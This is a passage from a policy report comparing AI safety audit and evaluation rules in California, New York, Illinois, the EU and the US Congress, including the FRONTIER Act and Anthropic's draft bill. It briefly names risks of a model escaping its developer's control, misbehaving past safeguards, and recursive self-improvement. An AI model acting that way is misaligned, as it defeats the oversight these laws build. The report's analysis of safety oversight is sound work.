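Legislators soon softened this into a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the victim could have won by proving otherwise. Legislators also told the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for the private bodies' plans.

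In a later rewrite, legislators dropped the legal protection altogether, gave the private bodies their present name, and moved the power to designate them to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. They then dropped the commission and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

They also narrowed the kind of audit the bill covered. In an earlier text, an audit assessed whether an AI system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final text, it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could assess these thoroughly without finding out whether the AI system was safe.

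The version that became law on 9 September 2026 gives the agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating verifiers. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and remains independent of the companies it assesses. A verifier may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but not on terms that depend on its findings. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending a verifier over matters such as misleading statements and lapses in cybersecurity.

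The law expressly does not require a company to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The final law also gives developers much less reason to volunteer for an audit. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This is better for victims than the original defence, which could have protected a careless company with a lenient certifier. But without that defence or a legal duty to be assessed, developers have little reason besides reputation to pay for an assessment.

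The public may not learn much from the assessments that do take place. Each designated verifier must report annually on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at any company. Earlier versions would have required verifiers to report on whether existing evaluation resources and safeguards were adequate.

#### The auditor register

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a register for auditors who assess AI systems for compliance with state law and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

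SB 813 is unclear about whether an organization that only tests models can register as a verifier. It defines a verifier as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits a company's internal controls for compliance with state law. A specialist that tests whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't do that. But another clause lets a verifier register without carrying out compliance audits, so the legislature seems to have wanted such specialists to qualify. The agency will have to reconcile the two provisions, and its decision matters because these specialists do much of the testing that a compliance audit leaves out.

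### California's plan to make testing compulsory

Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws within weeks of signing SB 813. TheWrap reports that the options included stationing a designated verifier inside each frontier company to carry out regular audits and evaluations. On 18 November 2026 he released the review's recommendations, which would replace the voluntary approach with a compulsory one.

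According to the governor's office, the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, and would require independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This requirement is much broader than the Illinois audit because outsiders would examine the models themselves, not only the company's compliance. It would also cover models before release, which matters because developers use their newest models internally for some time first.

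CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical skill. The state would consider having officials assign evaluators to developers instead of letting companies pick their own. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

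One recommendation is that the state add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a public computing service meant to widen access to AI. If five developers each paid auditors $4 million a year and the surcharge were 10 per cent (all invented figures), it would raise $2 million a year, which wouldn't buy much computing power. The surcharge would also add more to the cost of a thorough audit than a cursory one, which seems counterproductive, and none of the money would go to evaluation.

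The governor's office describes the standards as applying to all AI companies. Taken literally, that would cover far more companies than the few large developers that SB 53 regulates most strictly, and would revive concerns about small firms. Legislators may well add a threshold when they turn the recommendations into a bill.

None of this is law. CalMatters reports that legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). That makes a bill likely, but it could fail, as SB 1047 did.

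### New York: an audit removed, and a bill to restore it

New York's RAISE Act originally would have required large developers to retain an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, much like the requirement Illinois later enacted. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill became law, and later amendments brought the rest of the Act closer to California's SB 53. Under the version taking effect in January 2027, a large developer can satisfy the remaining disclosure duty by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. New York does give developers less time than California to report serious incidents, with a limit that Skadden puts at 72 hours, the same as in Illinois.

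The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would restore a yearly outside check. A third-party verifier would report whether the developer had complied with its framework and list any failures to comply. As with the Illinois audit, the developer would write the standard that the verifier applies.

But the drafters seem to have anticipated several of the problems in the Illinois text. The verifier would have to identify where a framework was too vague to assess properly. A company that promised outside testing only where useful could still pass, but the verifier would note the vagueness in the report. The verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and officials were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

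Under the bill, the verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing, whereas Illinois requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report. State officials could inspect the full report without redactions, which the Illinois audit provision doesn't allow.

Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, it could use only verifiers accredited by the state office that administers the RAISE Act. The office would have until July 2028 to write the accreditation rules, which would cover verifiers' expertise and conflicts of interest. It could bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for a period after they left the verifier. The office would also specify how much access verifiers get and the minimum contents of their reports, and it would review its rules every year.

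This sequence would let audits begin before the state had decided who was qualified to do them. The first verifiers might not be very good, but the office could learn from their work when it wrote its rules. Illinois will also start with auditors no public body has approved, but it has made no provision for approving them later.

The bill went to the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology in July. New York's two-year legislative term ends in December 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced in January.

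### The European Union: a duty to test, and a promise to let others test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model falls in this class if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by then into compliance.

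Article 55 doesn't require anyone outside the company to take part in testing, so a developer that runs all its own tests can comply if the tests are good enough. A recital, an explanatory passage that isn't binding on its own, mentions both internal testing and independent external testing.

The AI Act contains one compulsory route to outside evaluation. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, either to determine whether a developer is complying when the developer's own information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Article 92 is for investigating particular cases, so most models could reach the market without such an evaluation.

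#### What signatories of the Code have promised

The commitment to routine external evaluation comes from the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only this chapter. Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign the chapter must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that its alternative means of compliance are adequate. The Commission might decide that internal tests alone are inadequate for a very capable model, but the statute doesn't oblige it to.

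Signatories promise to have both their own staff and independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information.

The first exemption covers a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one. For each systemic risk, the company compares the new model with a reference model whose risk it has already found acceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm or score higher on quick benchmarks of the relevant abilities. The company also must not know of any other difference that could foreseeably raise the risk. A cheaper, slightly weaker version of last year's model would probably qualify. A model with much more virology knowledge would not qualify for biological risk, though it might for manipulation.

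This exemption saves scarce evaluators from repeating work on minor releases. But if the quick benchmarks miss a new ability, the company may skip the external evaluation that would have found it.

The second exemption applies if a company searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for twenty business days. A company that finds nobody may go ahead, but it has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. There are few specialist evaluators, so this exemption could become important if many developers need them in the same months. A company would also qualify more easily if it offered poor terms and good evaluators refused them, although the Commission could question that.

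The Code calls for adequate time and access for evaluators, but what counts as adequate mostly depends on the circumstances. Its benchmark for most risks and methods is at least twenty business days. That includes designing the tests, fixing faults in them and analysing the results, so the time left for running them is considerably shorter. Evaluators should also get enough computing power and engineering support. Where a test requires it, they should have access to the model's internal workings, its written reasoning, and a version with few or no safeguards. That version is useful because when a model refuses a task, evaluators can't tell from the refusal whether it could have done it.

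Signatories also promise that, after release, they will give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model for research on its systemic risks, again with an exemption for models as safe as earlier ones. They will not take legal action against evaluators who publish their findings, if the evaluators follow rules such as leaving user data alone and disclosing flaws responsibly. The three state laws give no such assurance to an American evaluator who tests a model without permission.

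The results go first to the EU's AI Office, in a report on each model that includes any available reports from external evaluators. A signatory that used no external evaluators has to explain why an exemption applied. The public may not learn about the exemption, because signatories have to publish a summary of the model report only where that is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. EU officials should get evidence on what the model can do, while the public in Illinois will get an edited report on whether the company followed its rules.

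### The duties side by side

The last two columns concern the outside check, or the disclosure or test that takes its place.

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | What is checked | How often | By whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Compliance with the framework and related duties, and internal controls | Every year | Auditor that the developer chooses | January 2028 |
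| California SB 53 | Same thresholds | No compulsory outside check; the developer discloses its use of evaluators | With each new model | Nobody outside the company | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors and verifiers | Their competence and independence | On application for designation, then yearly reports by verifiers | Government Operations Agency | Designation criteria due by January 2028 |
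| California recommendations (not law) | All AI companies, as the governor's office describes them | Safety of models | Through training, development and deployment | Verifiers that the state licenses | No date |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | No compulsory outside check; the developer discloses its use of evaluators | With each new model | Nobody outside the company | January 2027 |
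| New York A. 11636 (pending) | Large developers under the RAISE Act | Compliance with the framework, its clarity, redactions and public statements | Every year | Verifier that the developer chooses, with state accreditation from 2029 | 30 days after enactment, or after the RAISE Act takes effect if later |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Capabilities and systemic risks | No fixed interval | The developer; the Commission can order its own evaluation | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
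| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | Capabilities and systemic risks | For new models, unless an exemption applies | Independent evaluators that the developer appoints | On signing, from August 2025 |

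## What does the US government ask now, and what would bills in Congress add?

No federal law requires an AI developer to let outsiders test its models or audit its safety work. As of December 2026, the US government has a voluntary testing scheme and a promise from six companies to hire auditors. Several proposals in Congress would make outside checks compulsory. The main House bill and a rival draft from Anthropic would also stop states from imposing many checks of their own.

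### The voluntary arrangements

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers may give government agencies access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its wider release, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Agencies use classified benchmarks of a model's cybersecurity abilities to decide whether it is covered. The order states that it doesn't authorize a compulsory licence or any other compulsory approval.

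Thirty days is a maximum, so the agencies could get much less. The European Code's benchmark of twenty business days is about as long, but it is a minimum for most risks. Because the order focuses on cybersecurity, a model that was exceptionally good at designing biological viruses but ordinary at hacking would fall outside the scheme. CAISI could still test such a model under its separate agreements with developers.

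The White House had shared draft standards under the order with the leading companies by late July but had not published them, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The administration was also considering a new watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

The government does have binding ways to stop a model. Ten days after Trump signed the order, export controls led Anthropic to halt access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after officials lifted the controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign buyers and don't require anyone to evaluate a model's safety. But after seeing what happened to Anthropic, a rival may be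 less willing to refuse a voluntary test.

#### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. A committee of the company's board should be responsible for dealing with what they find.

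The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and doesn't specify what an auditor must test.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

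A company that misses these dates breaks no law. It could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, since the audit itself can be finished later. The minimum standards are due a month after that, so the first auditors may start work before a company has settled what they should check it against.

Nobody is responsible for deciding whether an auditor is good enough. Anthropic could name METR or Accenture as its auditor. OpenAI could say that Apollo, which is studying whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a misbehaving model, already does the work. That might be a fair reading of the accord. The accord probably adds the most at xAI, which had not promised to admit evaluators.

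Some in the administration have distrusted the specialists best placed to do this work. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials disliked many evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". The accord is a change from that position, and according to its text, "it may make sense to codify" the four steps in law later.

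### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on 4 June. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months to check whether they were following their safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI would have overseen the system. The draft would also have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for it through 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

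The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced in the US House on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill replaces the single group of large developers with tiers, and developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
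| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
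| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for continuous assessment |

These thresholds would cover different companies from the Illinois law. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million in that time would need a yearly audit under the federal bill but not under Illinois law, which starts at $500 million in revenue for a single year. A company that earns $600 million a year but has spent $900 million on AI over three years would need one under Illinois law but not under the federal bill.

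A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training let smaller companies build dangerous models, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

#### The yearly audit

The audit requirement for large developers closely follows the Illinois text, including its rules on the auditor's independence, the report's contents and the publication of a redacted copy.

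The federal bill improves on the Illinois law in two ways. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so a developer would have less freedom to set itself an easy standard. The developer would also have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions, so officials could read the full audit report.

A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so hiring an auditor 60 days late could cost up to $60 million. Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

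#### Continuous assessment

A very large developer's IVO would have to judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, which is harder than checking whether the company had followed its framework. It would also have to consider how the company used its models internally.

Under the bill, the developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The developer may impose security rules only if it tailors them narrowly to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

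The IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften a finding before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

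The bill doesn't expressly require the IVO to run the models itself. An applicant for a licence would have to describe its benchmarks and methods, and a licensed IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Because of that risk, an IVO would probably want to run its own tests or hire a specialist to run them, which the bill allows. The amount of testing would still depend on the Under Secretary's rules and on what each applicant proposed.

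A developer would not need a favourable report before releasing a model. It could release the model a week after an assessment, when the next regular report might be almost six months away. The Commerce Secretary would have an emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

#### The standard is hard to apply

The IVO would judge whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

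Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of something that has never happened. They might also disagree about the benefits, and the developer would probably supply most of those estimates.

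The definition's second weakness is that it leaves out whether the developer could make the model safer at little cost. A $100 million safeguard that halved the 1 per cent chance of disaster would save $5 billion in expected losses, but the model would pass without it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The definition could also allow a more profitable model to carry more risk than a less profitable one with the same abilities.

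The Under Secretary could ease the first problem by specifying how to estimate risks and benefits. The second problem is in the bill's definition, so rules might not be able to fix it.

A good reason to state a goal instead of naming tests is that tests written into a statute could soon become obsolete. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for letting licensed verifiers compete and improve their methods. But competition can improve assessments only if someone can tell which ones are better, and the cost-benefit standard makes that difficult.

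#### When the duties would start

Large developers would need an auditor within a year of enactment. Very large developers would have until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with capacity to take on a client. The Under Secretary would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days but would have no deadline for issuing a licence.

If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, for example, the licensing rules would be due by the end of 2027 and the audit duty would begin in July 2028. If the first IVO got its licence that month, the largest companies would have until July 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until early 2030. If no applicant qualified, continuous assessment would never start. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they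 are independent.

#### What the revised version changes

Trahan has been rewriting the bill since then and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main changes, citing a Politico report. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill, and would require developers to report more incidents. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

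An audit could give outsiders information about AI self-improvement that they now get only with a company's permission, as METR did at Anthropic. A legal requirement would give auditors similar access at companies that have offered less.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, based on its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would cover only developers that meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold.

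Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models. The evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. An enumerated risk is a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

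This draft improves on the FRONTIER Act's wording by clearly requiring evaluators to examine the models as well as the company. But registration usually involves less scrutiny than a licence. The threshold for alerting the government is also high, since a model could have serious weaknesses in its safeguards without posing an imminent risk.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. He also said Anthropic had done more than other frontier labs. Anthropic would have to obey the law it is drafting, which is a reason to read the draft carefully but doesn't show that the proposals are bad.

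### Proposals for government testing

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the government do the testing itself. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy before release. The department would estimate the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and use by foreign adversaries, and some of its tests would be classified. It could demand code, training data and model weights, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that refused would face daily fines.

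The Hawley–Blumenthal bill addresses the gap between release and evaluation that the FRONTIER Act leaves open. It would also require the department to begin testing within 90 days of enactment, which seems optimistic because the department would have to hire people and design the tests.

Lau and colleagues report that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in July that would create a framework for testing models before deployment. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models and has said third-party audits alone aren't enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter that cites the Washington Examiner.

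Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go furthest. Her National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to obtain a federal charter, as national banks do, and renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. High-risk systems would have to undergo tests in isolated government facilities and then receive federal approval before release. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the framework doesn't define an AI company and that Jayapal has not yet introduced it as a bill.

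The table sets out the voluntary schemes and the proposals with the most specific evaluation duties.

| Scheme or proposal | Who evaluates | When | Against what standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before wider release | None that a model must meet |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Auditor or evaluator that the company hires | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
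| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Independent auditor | Every year | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Licensed IVO | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Periodically | Listed catastrophic risks |
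| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Before release | Likelihood of listed incidents, including loss of control |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Federal testing facilities | Before release of high-risk systems | Demonstrated safety |

### Should federal law override state law?

The Trump administration tried to restrain state AI laws before it had a federal law to replace them. In December 2025 the president ordered agencies to challenge "onerous" state rules and consider withholding federal grants from states with such rules. Officials in both parties objected, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

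Congress can override state law by statute. The Great American AI Act draft would have suspended, for three years, state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children from AI and regulate how people and businesses use it.

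A state might argue that a law already in force doesn't impose a "new" obligation. The sponsors evidently disagree, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. California's plan for compulsory testing by licensed verifiers would almost certainly be barred too. California's new register of auditors might survive, because it places duties on auditors, not developers.

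The July text could also leave some developers with no audit duty. The override covers anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only above the bill's thresholds. The company in the earlier example, which earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI, would lose its Illinois audit and get no federal one. Developers above the thresholds could also go without audits for a time, because the override has no delayed start, while federal audits would begin a year after enactment. If the bill passed in 2027, Illinois might have to drop its audits just as they were due to begin.

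Supporters of an override want to spare companies a patchwork of fifty state laws. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, said such a patchwork could make the country fall behind China, MeriTalk reports. The argument has some force for AI law in general but is weaker so far for frontier safety, because the three states used one template and a company could meet most of their requirements with the same framework. The argument would become stronger if California and New York adopted the different verification systems they are now considering.

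Opponents don't trust Congress to keep up. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said state lawmakers were a "backstop for tech accountability" while Congress had stalled. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed the June draft for similar reasons. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led the House's AI task force with Obernolte, joined other Democrats in saying the draft couldn't be the basis for productive dialogue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two software trade groups supported the draft.

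In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the June draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that the draft was harmful on balance because of the state laws it would override. That seems reasonable, since the draft's own audit rules would have lapsed after three years. The FRONTIER Act reduced the problem by narrowing the override.

Amuse on X, citing the Washington Examiner, reports that OpenAI's lobbyists were supporting provisions of the FRONTIER Act by September. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so its position depends on whether its own draft counts as one.

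Trahan's revised version would make the federal rules a minimum. This would protect stricter state laws, but it could be hard to tell which laws are stricter. For example, Illinois would audit some companies that the federal bill leaves out, while the federal audit would give officials more information. A court comparing the two laws as a whole could reasonably find either one stricter. The provision would be easier to apply if it required courts to compare the laws duty by duty, or let states add requirements.

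### Prospects after the elections

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. The elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If H.R. 9925 doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

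Voters have given the new Congress a reason to act. In one exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, in November, and that more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks.

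But Democrats can't pass a law alone. They are four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate. Trump can also veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, about 30 more votes than Democrats have in the House and 11 more than they have in the Senate. His accord leaves open the possibility of a law, and it would be hard for him to dismiss a bill as extreme if it required the audits he has already endorsed.

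The override of state law may be the hardest part to settle. Trump has wanted to limit state AI laws since 2025, and many Democrats object to that. Trahan's revision would be easier for her own party to support, but it has so far lost her Obernolte's backing, and she would need Republicans like him to pass the bill into law.

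## Who should accredit and supervise the evaluators?

If a government requires outside audits, someone has to decide who is fit to carry them out. For now, developers mostly decide this themselves. NPR found that evaluators were working without uniform rules. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

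Evaluators have started writing their own rules. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported that a new association of algorithm auditors planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certification programme. More recently, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. But neither group can stop evaluators that ignore its rules from selling their services.

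A public body with the power to accredit evaluators could check them before they start work, supervise them afterwards, and remove those that fall short. Legislators can arrange this in at least four ways.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can withdraw a licence | What should keep the tester strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct government testing | A government agency | The agency's staff | Nobody, since the testers need no licence | The agency has no customers to lose |
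| Licensed private evaluators | The agency | Private organizations | The agency | Fear of losing the licence |
| Supervised industry body | The industry body, with the agency's approval | The body's staff, or auditors who follow its rules | The industry body, subject to the agency | Members want their rivals to follow the same rules, and the agency can overrule the body |
| Competing private regulators | Government sets the results it wants, and each regulator writes its own rules | The regulators | Government | A regulator whose clients do badly can lose its licence |

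### Government testers

A public tester doesn't rely on developers for income, so it gains no money from a lenient result. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting top technical staff at lower salaries than private companies pay.

But UK AISI relies on developers for access. It has no legal power to make them share models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its arrangements for early access have been under threat. A tester that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason not to offend that company. A legal right of access would remove this problem. Control over whether models are released would give the tester even more power. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* attributes much of the US Food and Drug Administration's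 strength to similar control.

The more power a government tester has, the more its motives matter. The Trump administration reportedly finished its framework for testing frontier models in early August 2026 but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A company that failed an unpublished test might not know whether it failed because its model was unsafe or because the White House was displeased with the company.

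Developers may also be less open with officials. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries that they would withhold sensitive information if another regulator could obtain it and use it against them.

### Private evaluators with a licence

Under a licensing system, the agency decides who is qualified and private organizations do the testing. One precedent is Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began by inspecting steam boilers, and Tech Policy Press has published a proposal to copy them for AI. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) draws on financial auditing instead. It proposes that the government require AI audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under public oversight.

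The AI researcher Deborah Raji has proposed an oversight board that would certify auditors, set their standards and oversee their work, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*. A regulator would also arrange access to data for certified auditors. Private evaluators could then see the evidence without relying on the developer's goodwill, which UK AISI cannot do.

Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the licences in the FRONTIER Act. He expects them to attract engineers from AI companies, people from the insurance industry and experts from government safety institutes, some of whom might not take a government salary.

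Some supporters hope private verifiers would also keep the facts separate from politics. Scholl doubts this in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, pointing out that the safety of vaccines hasn't kept them out of politics. A government that can withdraw a verifier's licence can put pressure on the verifier, so licensing reduces political influence only if officials need stated grounds to withdraw it.

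### An industry body under government supervision

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes modeling AI regulation on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Every American brokerage firm has to belong to FINRA, which writes rules for its members, examines them, and can fine them or ban them from the business. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget.

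The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes need the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. A member can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally in federal court.

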